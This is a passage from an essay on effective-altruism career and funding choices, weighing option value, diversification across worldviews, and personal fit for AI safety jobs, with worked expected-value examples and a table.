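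The Center on Long-Term Risk studies the sign of an action's effects before it acts. This can be worth far more than acting at once, but only if the research gives reliable answers in time. A similar policy is to build up money, skills and contacts now and decide later how to use them. In the discussion of *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a reader named Guillaume suggested this policy for AI, if it had little risk of backfiring. Johan replied that it might be riskier than other work, because it increases the number of people who act on limited information.

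Johan's reply resembles Karnofsky's objection to preserving a government's options. An option you hold yourself should be worth at least zero, because you can leave it unused whenever you expect it to do harm. That reasoning fails when someone else decides whether to use the option. Suppose a law gives the government a new power over AI that would do S of good if used well and S of harm if used badly. If there is a 40% chance of good use, a 45% chance of bad use and a 15% chance that no government ever uses the power, the law's expected value is 0.40S − 0.45S = −0.05S.

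Polaris and Johan prefer dividing effort between causes. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* quotes an old example of Karnofsky's with ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good to invest in as each of the others. He argued that spreading resources across all ten could still be better, because each extra dollar spent on one worldview does less than the last.

How far to spread resources depends on how quickly the returns fall. Suppose results grow with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the result. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview is worth 5, while splitting it equally among all ten is worth 14 × √0.1, or about 4.4. The best division gives the best worldview about 74% of the money and each of the others about 3%. It is worth √34, or about 5.8, which is about 17% more than funding the best worldview alone.

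A commenter named Jan objected that this reasoning applies to a large foundation but not to an individual, since one person adds too little to a cause to reduce its returns. He is right that it gives nobody a reason to spend a day a week on each of five causes, but it does help with choosing a single job. When a community has divided its effort in the best way, an extra dollar or hour does the same amount of good in every cause, so a newcomer loses nothing by going wherever they fit best. If the community has put too much into AI, as Johan suspects effective altruists may have, the newcomer should prefer another cause.

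Diversification also doesn't settle whether a cause does more good than harm. The example assumes that the work funded under each of the ten worldviews does good. A funder that includes a cause without knowing whether it helps or harms may be paying for harm, and diversifying further only reduces that cause's share of the budget.

### When fit outweighs the cause

Whichever policy someone prefers, they still have to compare particular jobs. Suppose a job in AI would do five times as much good as a job in another cause if a person did both equally well, and we can assume the other job does good rather than harm. If the person would do the AI job only a tenth as well as the other, it would do half as much good, and the other job would be the better choice. The AI job is better only if they would do it more than a fifth as well. If AI were a thousand times as important, the AI job would be better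 even if they did it only a tenth as well. Karnofsky can therefore give fit this much weight only because he doesn't believe that AI is many orders of magnitude more important.

The factor of five also depends on p, the chance that the AI job's effect is good. If the person assumed p was 60% when calculating it, then (2p − 1)S = 5 by the earlier formula, so S is 25. The table keeps S at 25 and varies p.

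| Chance that the AI job's effect is good | Value at equal fit | Value if done a tenth as well | How well they must do it to match the other job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 0.5 | a fifth as well |
| 55% | 2.5 | 0.25 | two-fifths as well |
| 52% | 1 | 0.1 | equally well |
| 51% | 0.5 | 0.05 | twice as well |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | impossible |
| 49% | −0.5 | −0.05 | impossible |

At Karnofsky's 51%, the person would have to be twice as good at the AI job as at the other one. If they had instead worked out the factor of five at 51%, S would be 250, and the AI job would be worth 50 at 60% but only 0.5 at 50.1%. So saying that one cause is five times as good as another means little without stating the odds assumed.

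In the table, poor fit only reduces how much work someone does, so a person who is bad at a harmful job does less harm, as the bottom row shows. But a person who lacks judgement or annoys an important official may have as much influence as anyone else and be more likely to use it badly. Lowering p from 60% to 55% reduces the expected value as much as halving the work. In a field where mistakes can reverse the effect, fit therefore affects both how much someone does and how likely it is to help.

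Fit can settle the choice even for someone who can't put a single number on p. If p could be anything from 45% to 57%, the AI job is worth between −2.5 and +3.5 at equal fit, so it isn't clear whether it is better than the other job, which is worth 1. For someone who would do the AI job a tenth as well, the range shrinks to between −0.25 and +0.35. The other job is then better at every probability in the range, as it is for anyone who would do the AI job less than about 29% as well.

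Most people don't know their fit before they try, and finding out usually takes little time. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of getting an AI job that they would do half as well as their other option, which is worth 1. If p is 60%, the AI job is worth 2.5. Applying, with the other job as a fallback, is then worth 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.3, less the time spent applying. If p is 52%, the AI job is worth only 0.5, and applying would be a waste of time unless they expected to learn something that changed their estimate.
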